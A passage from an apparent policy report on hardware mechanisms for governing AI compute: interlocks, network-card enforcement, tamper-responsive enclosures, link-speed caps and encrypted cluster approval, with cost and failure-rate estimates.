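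Past security flaws in these controllers are a reason for caution. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned in *Supermicro Releases Security Updates* (2019) that remote attackers could use flaws in the controllers of three Supermicro server platforms to take over a system. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let attackers bypass authentication in MegaRAC, management software made by AMI. According to The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild*, the flaw affects servers from Asus, HPE, Lenovo and several other makers.

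NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official record of the flaw, shows that on 25 June 2025 CISA added it to its list of flaws known to have been exploited, with a 16 July deadline for action. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first management-controller flaw on that list. Attackers may have targeted these controllers earlier without CISA publicly acknowledging it.

A compromised controller is especially serious because its firmware runs outside the operating system's control and has full access to the server's resources, as Censys' *CISA Warning Issued for AMI MegaRAC SPx* explains. If the controllers also enforced licences, an outsider who took them over could shut down accelerators across a data centre. An operator evading a rule may not need a security flaw, since it normally holds the administrator's password. A guarantee processor on the module should therefore be a separate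 chip with its own keys, which the management software can't change.

### How an interlock works

A sensor, an add-in device or a management controller sits beside the flow of data, so somebody can falsify its readings while the accelerator works normally. An interlock sits in the flow itself and, in its full form, is the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, gives the example of requiring instructions to pass through the compliance processor (its name for the guarantee processor) before the accelerator can load them.

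An interlock could work like this:

1. A kernel or a block of data arrives in the interlock's buffer, a small holding memory.
2. The guarantee processor reads the buffer, or a sample of what passes through it, and checks the contents against the rules and against the work the operator declared.
3. If the contents are acceptable, the interlock passes them on. If they aren't, it holds them back, and the accelerator soon has nothing to work on.
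4. Results leave by the same path. The interlock can record where they go, and encrypt them so that only approved devices can read them.

The verifier can treat the accelerator as a black box, because the evidence comes from what enters and leaves it. Petrie and Aarne expect this to make the design quicker to adapt to new accelerators and to reduce how much their makers have to disclose. This evidence also shows how chips work together, which readings from a single chip can't reveal.

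But a black box can do a lot of computation between inputs. If a kernel contains a loop that runs until some condition is met, reading the kernel may not show whether it will run for a second or a week. The interlock could then set a time limit, or follow the calculation by reading the accelerator's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne think an interlock could probably read the memory, since it already sits on a data path.

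A control could go on the die, on a chiplet (a small separate die) next to it, in the high-bandwidth memory, or in a separate device that relays network traffic. High-bandwidth memory is attractive because every leading accelerator uses it and it holds the model's weights. Today's memory stacks have little or no programmable computing ability, but Samsung and other makers are trying to add it.

The closer the interlock is to the die, the more data it has to handle. A delay near the die also slows the chip more, because the chip uses its memory far more often than the network. An interlock may need upgrading when links get faster, whereas a passive sensor can often stay as it is. Petrie and Aarne suggest a lighter version that reads the buffer and leaves the encryption to other hardware.

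### Turning the network card into an interlock

Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising part for outsiders to modify. All the traffic an accelerator exchanges with other servers over the scale-out network goes through it. Modern cards, such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, already have programmable processors and hardware that encrypts data as it passes through. They can read accelerator memory directly, and they are typically simpler than a CPU, so an attacker has fewer places to look for flaws.

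Network cards could enforce rules either through new firmware on existing cards or through new cards with a purpose-built guarantee processor. The firmware would need the card maker's signature, and in NVIDIA's racks the card maker is usually NVIDIA. The new cards would instead need the data-centre operator's cooperation. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have secure boot, a buffer on the data path and enough storage for months of logs.

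The most ambitious use of the card is to check a running description of the whole job:

1. Before each calculation, the CPU or the accelerator declares which block of memory will change and how.
2. The card reads the declaration from memory.
3. If the declaration says that data will go to another server, the card checks this directly, because the data passes through it.
4. If it describes a calculation, the card reads part of the inputs and results and recomputes a few values.
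5. The guarantee processors combine their records and work out, for example, how many accelerators were linked or whether the job was training a model.

Petrie and Aarne recommend focusing research on this method, because it is more private than a manual audit and harder to fool than a classifier. They estimate that the description language, the checks and the translation tools would take about 24 person-years. They leave open how hard it would be to falsify the whole description if the network traffic were genuine but the memory readings weren't.

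The guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40 person-years to design, and the whole third-party programme, including an enclosure, would cost an estimated $10 million to $100 million. If the parts fit existing servers easily, deployment could take 2 to 4 years, compared with 3.7 to 7.9 years for a new circuit on the die. If they don't, deployment will have to wait for the accelerator designers.

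Installing the cards would be a small part of the job. With one network card per GPU, as on a Blackwell board, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 10,000 cards. If each swap took half an hour, installation would take 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of one technician's time. Technicians could spread the work over normal maintenance.

Updates could reach the cards as signed firmware, and each card could reject any update signed by too few of the approved parties. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each operating licence specify the lowest firmware version it covers, so an operator with an old, flawed version would lose its licence at the next renewal. The earlier design for licensing in the accelerator's own firmware doesn't include this version requirement.

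### Amazon's Nitro cards

Amazon already uses network cards for security on a large scale. Its cloud runs many customers' virtual machines (software computers that share one physical server), and its Nitro system moves security-sensitive work from the server's CPU to a separate card. According to Petrie and Aarne, the card is then a hardware boundary between the virtual machines. Other cloud companies do something similar but publish less about it.

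Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that Amazon was also working on custom cards that could encrypt all traffic between servers. Amazon puts its own cards into NVIDIA racks, so a company other than NVIDIA can replace this part without redesigning the accelerator.

Nitro is a weaker precedent for enforcing rules. Amazon designs the cards, owns the servers and employs the technicians, and the cards protect it from customers who have no physical access to them. A governance card would have to work against the owners of the servers, who do. Adoption could also be difficult, because large cloud companies such as Amazon already have their own hardware and protocols for networking and encryption. Petrie and Aarne think those companies could replace them with a flexHEG version, but that doing so would be costly.

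### What the card misses

Most of the data an accelerator moves never reaches the network card. A card running at 800 gigabits per second carries 100 gigabytes per second, a ninth of an H100's NVLink bandwidth and a thirtieth of its memory bandwidth. The card can sample memory, but NVLink traffic does not pass through it.

In a Rubin or Blackwell rack, NVLink joins 72 GPUs, so a job that fits in one rack may never use the network card. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU used earlier, one rack would perform 7 × 10²³ operations in 289 days, less than 1 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold. Reaching the threshold in that time takes about 139 racks, which have to exchange data through their network cards. The network card is therefore a good place to enforce rules on the largest training runs, but a poor place to enforce rules on inference or fine-tuning, which may fit in a rack or a single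 server.

Code and data can also reach an accelerator without passing through the network card. Kernels come from the host CPU, usually without crossing the scale-out network. The server also has a front-end connection to storage and the internet, and a management connection. Making the card a full interlock would require sealing the CPU and accelerators together and guarding every connection that leaves the seal. This is easier with an H100 server, where NVLink can stay inside the box, than with a Blackwell tray, where NVLink runs to switches elsewhere in the rack. With Blackwell, the seal would have to cover the whole rack, or the NVLink traffic would need separate protection.

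Storing what passes through the cards isn't practical either, because ten thousand cards at full speed would carry a petabyte per second. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, lists the data rate and encrypted traffic that the tap can't read as obstacles for network taps in general. He also notes that the strongest taps would need redesigned versions of the proprietary hardware next to the chip, which takes away much of the advantage of retrofitting.

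### Can both sides trust the device?

Rival states that agree on a rule need a guarantee processor they both trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a separate processor needs far less performance than the AI chip, which should make it easier to design, but that there is little precedent for a fast processor that rivals trust. Governments would have to start developing one well before they needed it.

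Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Inspectors may find the regular structure of these chips easier to check, and varying the configuration would make it harder to plant a useful flaw at the factory.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey which concluded that no single verification technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The paper's own design avoids this problem by using passive optical splitters, which let each side check the other's equipment by observing the same light signal. But the design covers only traffic entering and leaving the data centre.

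### Taking the control out again

An operator can remove any of these devices. The accelerators work exactly as before without a clamp or an add-in card. Removing the network card cuts a server off from the cluster, but an ordinary card would restore the connection. An operator could also leave the device in place and feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking readings from several independent sources, since the operator would then have to make a false memory reading agree with a genuine power reading.

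A sealed enclosure around the accelerator and the card would make both kinds of tampering harder, and Petrie and Aarne rely on one. Another defence is to pair the accelerator and the card with a cryptographic key. Whoever assembles the server records the card's public key in the accelerator. At every start-up the accelerator sends the card a random number and runs only if the card returns it correctly signed, so an ordinary replacement card would fail. Ruiloba Portilla describes a similar commercial measure, in which a new server won't start until the customer enters a secret known only to the customer and the manufacturer.

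Pairing requires the accelerator's firmware to run the check, so it depends on the chipmaker, whose cooperation the retrofit was meant to make less necessary. If the cards checked only one another, an operator could replace them all with ordinary cards and run the cluster without the control. A correct signature shows that the card is present and working, but not that all the data passes through it. A paired card therefore still needs an enclosure, or at least inspections, to stop the operator from adding a route around it.

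Inspections work well against large-scale removal. If an operator replaced 500 of 10,000 cards, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one replacement. If the operator replaced only five, to pass results between two supposedly separate clusters, the chance would be about 3 percent.

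## Sealed enclosures around the hardware

A sealed enclosure is a physical barrier around an accelerator and the parts that check its use, such as a guarantee processor or a paired network card. It stops an operator who owns the machine from rewiring, replacing or bypassing those parts, but it doesn't measure a computation or decide whether to allow it.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs of tampering, like the foil under the lid of a medicine bottle, so it helps only if people inspect it and act on what they find. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts during the intrusion by erasing secret keys or destroying the chip. It works when nobody is there, but it can also go off by mistake.

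### Deterring a hidden cheat, stopping an open one

Evidence of tampering deters an operator that has something to lose from discovery, even if the seals are not very good. Suppose inspectors examine every enclosure at a site, and each intrusion has a 10 percent chance of leaving a visible trace. An operator who opened 100 enclosures would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of escaping notice. With five enclosures the chance would be 59 percent, which matters for a cap on cluster size because an operator may be able to evade the cap with a few compromised devices. The calculation also assumes that the chance of detection is independent for each intrusion. An operator who learned to replace the seal perfectly could open all 100 enclosures without leaving a trace.

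Tamper-evident seals do nothing against an operator that no longer minds discovery. If a state left a treaty with 10,000 accelerators behind such seals, all of them would still work. With tamper-responsive barriers, it would have to defeat the response on each enclosure. If each enclosure held one accelerator and half the attempts succeeded, the state would keep 5,000 and destroy the rest, not counting those it ruined while learning how. So a response that sometimes fails can still be useful, as long as the attacker hasn't found a method that works nearly every time.

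### Detecting an intrusion

The simplest methods come from nuclear inspections, which use tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras. Both should be fairly easy to adapt, and data centres usually have cameras already. But some seals from the Cold War can apparently be broken, so Petrie and Aarne suggest using several kinds of protection together.

A tamper-responsive enclosure needs sensors that work all the time. A common type is a conductive mesh:

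1. A thin conductor runs back and forth through the enclosure wall.
2. A circuit inside measures the conductor's electrical resistance, or its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage).
3. A tool that breaks or disturbs the mesh changes the measurement.
4. If the change is large enough, the circuit triggers the response, ideally within milliseconds.

Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages, and unusual temperatures or rates of temperature change. Some designs measure how radio waves travel inside the enclosure, but researchers had used only metal probes to test the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite. To avoid a single point of failure, several sensors could each trigger the response independently. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest having the protections check one another, so that disabling one sets off the rest.

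The sensors need a battery to protect the enclosure in a warehouse or during a power cut. The designer has to decide whether to treat a flat battery as tampering, which would destroy healthy accelerators, or ignore it, which would leave the enclosure unprotected.

A protected power supply could also run a clock. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) recommends placing a real-time clock under tamper detection. Offline licences could then expire on a set date.

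A physically unclonable function (PUF) can do without the battery. A PUF is a physical feature that varies by chance from one copy to the next, so that measuring it produces a secret key unique to that device. The feature can be the mesh in the enclosure wall:

1. At start-up, a circuit measures the mesh and derives the key.
2. The key decrypts something the accelerator can't work without, such as its firmware.
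3. If somebody has damaged the wall since the last start, the measurements are different, the key is wrong and the firmware stays unreadable.

Deriving the key might take seconds, so a PUF may be too slow to stop an intrusion into a running machine unless the machine also has active sensors. The encrypted firmware is another weak point, because an attacker who obtained one readable copy, perhaps from an employee of the chipmaker, could use it on every accelerator of that type. Petrie and Aarne mention encrypting the accelerator's tuning settings as an alternative. If those settings differed from chip to chip, one leaked copy would be less useful.

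### What happens after the alarm

The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure protects. A thief after model weights gets nothing if the device erases its data and keys in time. But an operator trying to escape a usage rule may not care about losing the keys, because it wants the hardware's computing power.

| Response | What it requires | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the signing keys | Power during the intrusion | The accelerator can no longer sign reports, but may still compute |
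| Erase a key needed at start-up | Firmware that depends on the key | The accelerator won't start without another copy of the protected firmware |
| Discharge large capacitors into the chip | Fairly simple additions to the circuit board | Excess voltage permanently damages the chip |
| Set off many antifuses | Changes to the die | The chip no longer has the configuration it needs to work |
| Ignite nanothermite, a material that burns very hot | Reactive material on the chip's surface | Heat destroys critical components |

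Capacitors look like the best choice for retrofitting because they need no change to the die. Petrie and Aarne describe nanothermite as more experimental. In the flexHEG overview, Petrie and colleagues make key erasure part of the basic design and permanent disablement optional, so a buyer who needs only verification wouldn't have to accept a self-destruct mechanism.

Someone also has to find out when erasure happens. Every accelerator could send a frequent signal that all is well, so that inspectors can investigate any that go silent. This is easy if the site allows outgoing messages. An isolated military data centre might not, and inspectors would then have to collect the records in person.

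### Security modules with the highest rating

Banks and governments have used tamper-responsive devices for decades to protect cryptographic keys. The American standard for these devices, FIPS 140, has four levels. According to Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*, Level 2 adds tamper evidence, Level 3 adds detection and response, and Level 4 adds stronger physical protection against advanced attacks. Tech Monitor reported that IBM's 4758 card was the first product to reach Level 4, under the original version of the standard.

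Few products have followed. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating, all from IBM or Private Machines, a small company in Brooklyn. IBM's 4770 is a server card for tasks such as payment security. IBM says its sensors destroy the card's secrets and leave it permanently inoperable if they detect tampering. Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 is a separate unit that immediately erases its keys when it detects tampering, according to NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021).

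These ratings come from FIPS 140-2, a standard that is being replaced by FIPS 140-3. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives 21 September 2026 as the end date for the 4770's validation, the same day NIST said it would move the remaining FIPS 140-2 validations to a historical list. The ENFORCER R1's end date was 23 May 2026, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*. Its successor, the R2, was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. A regulator therefore couldn't simply require "a current FIPS 140-2 Level 4 seal", although an expired certificate doesn't mean that anybody has found a flaw in the enclosure.

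The security record is encouraging but limited. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current IBM or Private Machines devices, though somebody did break an older IBM coprocessor. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders can't easily judge them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost of defeating each further device is hard to estimate.

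The owner of a bank's security module wants the seal to work, because the keys inside may be worth far more than the hardware. An operator of AI accelerators might instead want to defeat thousands of seals. A Level 4 rating doesn't measure the cost of an attack, so it doesn't show whether defeating each seal would cost more than $100,000 per chip, the attacker's budget in the off-switch example.

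### From 23 watts to 1,200

IBM's 4770 draws at most 23.44 watts. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell accelerator, dissipates up to 1,200 watts, about 51 times as much. The 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack can therefore produce 86 kilowatts of heat, not counting the CPUs and switches, and all of it has to cross the barrier.

One option is to put the barrier between the chip and its cooler. Suppose a very good seal adds 0.01 °C of temperature difference for every watt that flows through it. That would add about a quarter of a degree on IBM's card but 12 °C on a B200, where the chip would run hotter unless the cooling system made up the difference. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a barrier in this position to be very thin and to conduct heat very well.

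The barrier could instead go around both the chip and the cooler, but then the heat has to get out through the wall. With air cooling, the air could pass through a metal foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, while radio sensors check the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. With a closed loop, only heat would cross the wall, but a technician couldn't repair the inner loop without opening the enclosure.

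Temperature sensors are another difficulty. IBM specifies that the air around a working 4770 must stay between 5 and 40 °C. Outside that range, the tamper sensors may permanently disable the card even if nobody has touched it. The limits apply from the time of manufacture, so IBM wants the card shipped in an insulated box with gel packs. Accelerators in a large training run have repeated power swings of about 30 percent, so their sensors would have to tolerate changes that might trigger the sensors on IBM's card. Looser limits would cause fewer false alarms but make attacks harder to detect.

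Private Machines' ENFORCER SRX1, which encloses a whole server, is a closer precedent. The company describes it as the first FIPS 140-2 Level 4 certified "cloud-ready server", according to HashiCorp's *Private Machines*. However, the SRX1 doesn't show that the same kind of barrier could let out several kilowatts of heat.

There don't seem to be any published test results for a sealed enclosure built around AI accelerators. Petrie and Aarne proposed one as a research project, with a first tamper-evident version ready to deploy in 1 to 3 years. They estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras would take 2 to 10 person-years. They would also test the design under realistic data-centre conditions and hire outside specialists to attack it. A tamper response strong enough to withstand a state that attacks openly might need a separate project, possibly run by governments with access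 to classified research.

### How many accelerators behind one seal?

Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around each chip. But hardware breaks, and a seal that nobody may open turns an ordinary repair into a loss. Assume that 5 percent of accelerators fail each year, independently of one another. The chance that *n* accelerators all survive the year is then 0.95ⁿ. For a cluster of 10,000, this gives:

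| Accelerators per enclosure | Chance of a year without a failure | Enclosures with a failure each year | Accelerators in those enclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 | 500 |
| 4 (a Blackwell tray) | 81% | about 460 | about 1,860 |
| 8 (an H100 server) | 66% | about 420 | about 3,370 |
| 72 (a full rack) | 2.5% | about 135 | about 9,750 |

If one failure put the whole enclosure out of use, an operator with sealed racks would lose nearly the entire cluster in a year. The 5 percent failure rate is an assumption, but even at 1 percent, about half of the racks would have a failure each year.

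Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough idea of how high the failure rate might be. Hardware faults interrupted it at a rate of up to about 15 times a year for every 100 accelerators. Fewer accelerators than that probably needed replacing, since some of the faults would have been in other parts and others presumably needed only a restart. If 15 percent of accelerators failed each year, a group of eight would have only a 27 percent chance of getting through a year without a failure.

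Spare capacity makes large enclosures much more practical. If an operator treated 8 of the 72 GPUs in a rack as spares, it would have a 99 percent chance of still having 64 working GPUs after a year at the 5 percent failure rate. Over three years, roughly the working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI accelerator, an average of about ten GPUs per rack would fail. The operator would then need 15 spares to have a 95 percent chance of keeping the other 57 GPUs' worth of capacity.

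An operator could use the spares too. If it used every working GPU, it would lose about 7 percent of the rack's computing over the three years. That is more than the 5 percent cost increase that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept to satisfy a regulation. The calculation also ignores failures of the switches, pumps and power supplies inside the rack, any of which might affect many GPUs at once.

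How much a failed accelerator disrupts a cluster depends on the network. In NVIDIA's rack, the GPUs connect through central switches, so if one fails, the others can still communicate. Google's TPUs are arranged in a grid, where a failed device makes it harder to route data.

Supervised repairs would reduce the need for spares. If technicians opened each of the 139 racks once a quarter with inspectors present, the inspectors would attend about 556 openings a year, a little over two per working day. At the 5 percent failure rate, fewer than 1 percent of the GPUs would be out of service on average. The inspectors would also have to check that nobody disguised tampering as maintenance. With a tamper-responsive rack, somebody would need the authority to switch the response off, and whoever held that authority could open every rack. Requiring signatures from several parties, as for firmware updates,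 would reduce that risk.

Large enclosures also give an attacker more chips for each success. At $100,000 per chip, the attacker could spend $7.2 million on opening a 72-GPU rack, compared with $800,000 for an eight-GPU server.

With larger enclosures, each false alarm would disable more accelerators at once. If one enclosure in 1,000 went off by mistake each year, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would lose about ten a year on average, whatever the size of the enclosures. If each enclosure held a rack of 72, the cluster would lose a whole rack at once about every seven years. A cooling failure that set off every enclosure in a hall would be far worse, and spare GPUs inside the racks wouldn't help.

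### Chip, tray, rack or building

| Boundary | Attack surface | Repair | Cooling | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Small; reaching the logic probably takes specialised machines | Replace the chip and its seal together | Barrier must be thin and conduct heat well | Slowest, because it needs the chipmaker |
| Tray | Larger, with openings for cables and cooling | Replace the tray, or keep spare accelerators in it | Air or liquid must carry heat through the wall | Faster if it fits standard tray dimensions |
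| Rack | Larger still; one breach exposes up to 72 GPUs | Spare accelerators or supervised opening | Room for a heat exchanger at the wall | Faster if it fits a standard rack |
| Building | Every entrance, and everybody who works inside | Normal repairs, with people watching | Existing cooling | Probably fastest, using locks, seals and cameras |

The boundary also determines how much data needs encryption. If an H100's memory and NVLink connections stay inside the barrier, only the PCIe traffic must be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting it would take about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, much less than encrypting the NVLink or memory traffic. A larger enclosure saves computing power on encryption but loses some when parts fail. Dedicated encryption hardware might reduce that saving.

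A small seal can also work inside a larger one. A chip-level seal could go on early in the supply chain, before a distributor or operator receives the chip. An outer barrier around the tray or rack would make it harder to bring the specialised machines close enough to attack the inner seal.

A signed update can change the rules that the guarantee processor enforces inside an enclosure, but it can't repair a weakness in the wall. If somebody found a reliable way through a particular mesh, the owner would have to replace the enclosure or put another one around it. Adding an outer layer is possible after installation, unlike correcting read-only code on a die.

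If an operator altered an accelerator before retrofitting a sealed enclosure, the intact seal would protect the alteration. An inspector would therefore have to check the hardware and watch the installation, or rely on a trusted factory. Petrie and Aarne want different organisations to be able to make the enclosure and the guarantee processor, so that no single supplier has to be trusted with both. Under a treaty, two governments could also each fit their own tamper-evident seal to the same enclosure, and neither could then open it without risking a broken seal that the other would find.

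## Controls in switches and chip-to-chip links

The largest training runs need thousands of accelerators constantly exchanging data. A regulator could therefore restrict how fast each chip exchanges data, or with which other chips, without limiting the chip's own calculations.

### Why training needs fast links

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, about seven times what a Rubin GPU's memory holds. Developers therefore split each copy of the model across many GPUs, which pass intermediate results to one another many times in every training step. They also run many copies side by side on different data. After each step, the GPUs average the copies' gradients, which are the adjustments to the weights calculated from each copy's data.

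Suppose each copy fills a 72-GPU rack and a step takes ten seconds. If every GPU has a 100-gigabyte-per-second network card, it can send its 28-gigabyte share of the gradients in about 0.3 seconds. Over a single 10-gigabit line between two cities, the whole exchange would take about 27 minutes, and the racks would have to repeat it after every ten-second step.

Scale-up networks mostly carry the traffic within one copy of a model. Over NVLink, GPUs can read and write each other's memory directly, through switch chips that NVIDIA also designs. UALink is an open alternative backed by AMD and other companies. Its first specification, from 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one group. Scale-out networks carry most of the traffic between copies. They use Ethernet or InfiniBand, send data in packets through network cards, and can join tens of thousands of chips.

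An NVLink switch handles traffic among the GPUs in its rack, so NVIDIA could in principle write firmware that refuses to forward data for an unapproved chip. In a scale-out network, however, the operator can buy switches from another supplier or run a cable around one. A switch also has information only about its neighbours, which makes it hard to determine whether it belongs to a cluster of 500 chips or 50,000. O'Gara and colleagues add that nobody has worked out how to enforce limits in network equipment without disturbing the non-AI traffic that uses it. For these reasons, most proposals put the limit at the chip's end of the link.

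### Capping the speed

The simplest control is a cap on link speed, which the United States has tried. A maker can set the cap in fuses or firmware before the chip ships, and the cap needs no list of approved partners or outside service.

The export rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second in total and its processing performance was at least 4,800. Processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's A100 met both thresholds, with links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same with the H100, reducing the links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 in the Chinese version, the H800.

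BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link test after 13 months. From 17 November 2023, simpler criteria used processing performance and performance per unit of chip area, and ignored link speed. The H800 scored about 15,800 for processing performance, more than three times the main threshold, so NVIDIA could no longer sell it to China without a licence.

By then Chinese companies had bought H800s. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights trained on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, training took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At the rate of useful operations assumed for the 289-day run, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 4 percent of a 10²⁶ threshold.

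DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to save bandwidth. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. DeepSeek arranged the routing so that each piece went to at most four servers. It also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 computing blocks, or 15 percent, to manage communication between servers. An H100 cluster would probably have needed some of this too, so the slower links accounted for only part of that 15 percent.

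The cap on the H800 was mild, since its links were still 44 percent as fast as the H100's, and it didn't apply to the scale-out network. According to a later DeepSeek paper, each server had eight 400-gigabit network cards to make up for the slower NVLink. A cap at 1 percent of normal speed would have been a much greater obstacle. DeepSeek's use of the H800 therefore mainly shows that a mild cap on one type of link slows a skilled developer only a little, at least with 2,000 chips.

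American rules have since moved further from link speed. In January 2026, BIS allowed case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both limits apply to what one chip can do with its own memory.

### A fixed set of partners

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a stricter limit in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Their "fixed set" lets a chip communicate at full speed with a short list of devices and only very slowly with any others. They wanted features that could justify exempting a chip from export controls. The fixed set might do so because a buyer could use the chips for ordinary work but would struggle to combine them into a supercomputer.

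A fixed set could work like this:

1. Whoever assembles the group, or pod, records in each chip the identities of the others.
2. At start-up, each chip asks its partners to prove their identities with a signature, and checks that nobody has changed the firmware.
3. Within the pod, the chips exchange data at full speed.
4. Data for any other destination has to use a channel whose speed the chip limits.
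5. If a chip finds an unlisted partner or altered firmware, it shuts down.

Pod size limits how much computing one isolated group of GPUs can do. A pod of 576 GPUs would perform about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 289 days, or 6 percent of the threshold. A regulator could allow more by approving larger pods, but only for new equipment.

The limit has to cover every data path out of the chip. An operator could send data over PCIe to the host CPU, and from there to chips in another pod. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be slower than a direct link, and suggest adding delay to the PCIe connection to deter it further. But the CPU also uses that connection to send the accelerator its work, so the extra delay could slow legitimate jobs.

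Repairs are harder to handle because each new chip has an identity that the pod doesn't recognise. If 5 percent of GPUs fail each year, a 576-GPU pod needs about 29 replacements a year. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can update the list securely. The pod could accept a replacement only with a signed order that also removes an old chip, so that the total never rises. The "fixed" set would then depend on whoever signs those orders, and anyone who stole the signing key could enlarge every pod.

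O'Gara and colleagues also see a commercial use. Some customers have bought NVIDIA's gaming cards in bulk and linked them for AI training, which breaks the company's terms. If the cards couldn't be linked in large groups, NVIDIA could keep its gaming and AI markets separate.

### Approving a cluster with encryption keys

The third control lets clusters change from job to job, and requires approval for each one. The flexHEG protocol, sketched earlier for the 576-chip cap, does this by controlling which devices can decrypt a chip's traffic. Petrie and Aarne set out seven steps:

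1. The operator declares a map of the cluster, giving each device's identity and listing which devices will send data to which others.
2. The guarantee processor at each accelerator reads the map and lists the devices that its accelerator needs to send to.
3. It then needs their public keys. In the version with approval, it asks an outside governance service, which can attach limits on bandwidth or time, and which returns a certificate along with the keys. In the decentralised version, the processor looks up the keys in a table stored locally, and nobody has to approve anything.
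4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each approved receiver's public key and sends the copies out.
6. Each receiver decrypts the session keys sent to it. It can also check that it has permission to communicate with each sender, perhaps using the certificate from step 3.
7. The receiver loads the approved keys into the hardware that decrypts incoming data, and the job can start.

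Only the version with approval enforces a cap, and the service would have to check more than each map on its own. If an operator declared two clusters of 576 chips that shared one chip, each map would be within the limit, but the shared chip could pass results between the clusters. The service would need to count the two clusters as one. It would also need a rule for chips that leave one cluster and join another with data still in memory.

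The decentralised version depends on a trustworthy table of keys. The chipmaker would usually supply it, and NVIDIA already provides something similar for checking chips at sites without an internet connection. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare the tables.

Each sender uses one session key for all its receivers, because chips in AI clusters often send the same data to many others. A cluster of 10,000 chips that all exchanged data directly would need 10,000 session keys instead of about 100 million. Each guarantee processor would still have to encrypt its key 9,999 times at the start, which would take about ten seconds at a millisecond each. Petrie and Aarne think this work may become significant in very large clusters, and that a central approval service would reduce it.

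The shared key is also the weak point, because every receiver has a copy. An attacker who broke into one device could read everything its partners sent to it and send false data in their names. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a fingerprint of their recent traffic with their private keys. That would expose impersonation, but it wouldn't stop the attacker from reading the traffic.

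Another complication is that some switches do arithmetic on passing data, such as adding up gradients from several GPUs, so they must be able to read the data. Each of these switches would need its own guarantee processor and keys, and would be one more device to protect.

### What encryption costs

The protocol uses AES-GCM, a common method that hides data and also shows whether anybody has changed it. Petrie and Aarne estimate its cost on an H100 that does the encryption with its own computing units. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to the data, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The check against changes adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations per second, so the share of its computing power is

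share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

| Traffic | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of the H100 | Extra time on the 289-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% | 1 to 2 days |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.8 × 10¹³ | 3% | 10 days |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 11% | 37 days |

(Petrie and Aarne's own PCIe line misprints the bandwidth as 3,000 gigabytes per second. The correct figure of 128 gives their result.)

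These are order-of-magnitude figures. They assume that every link always runs at full speed, which overstates the overhead, and that a GPU encrypts data as efficiently as it does the arithmetic it was designed for, which may understate it.

Dedicated encryption circuits would avoid most of the loss. The AES-GCM encryption method turns a counter into a stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the data. The hardware can prepare this stream in advance, so encryption adds almost no delay. The hardware must never use the same counter value twice with the same key, because an attacker could then learn secret information. The H100 already has AES-GCM circuits for PCIe, but not for NVLink. The fastest network cards encrypt data at only about a ninth of NVLink's speed.

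Customers also want encrypted links to protect their models from theft, so chipmakers have a commercial reason to build them. This control would therefore be cheaper to introduce than one that serves only regulation. The regulator would still need the chips to refuse keys for unapproved partners, a feature customers haven't asked for.

| | Speed cap | Fixed set | Encrypted cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
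| Cheapest way round it | Use other links and write more efficient software | Tamper with a few chips that connect two pods | Tamper with a few approved devices, or steal the approval key |
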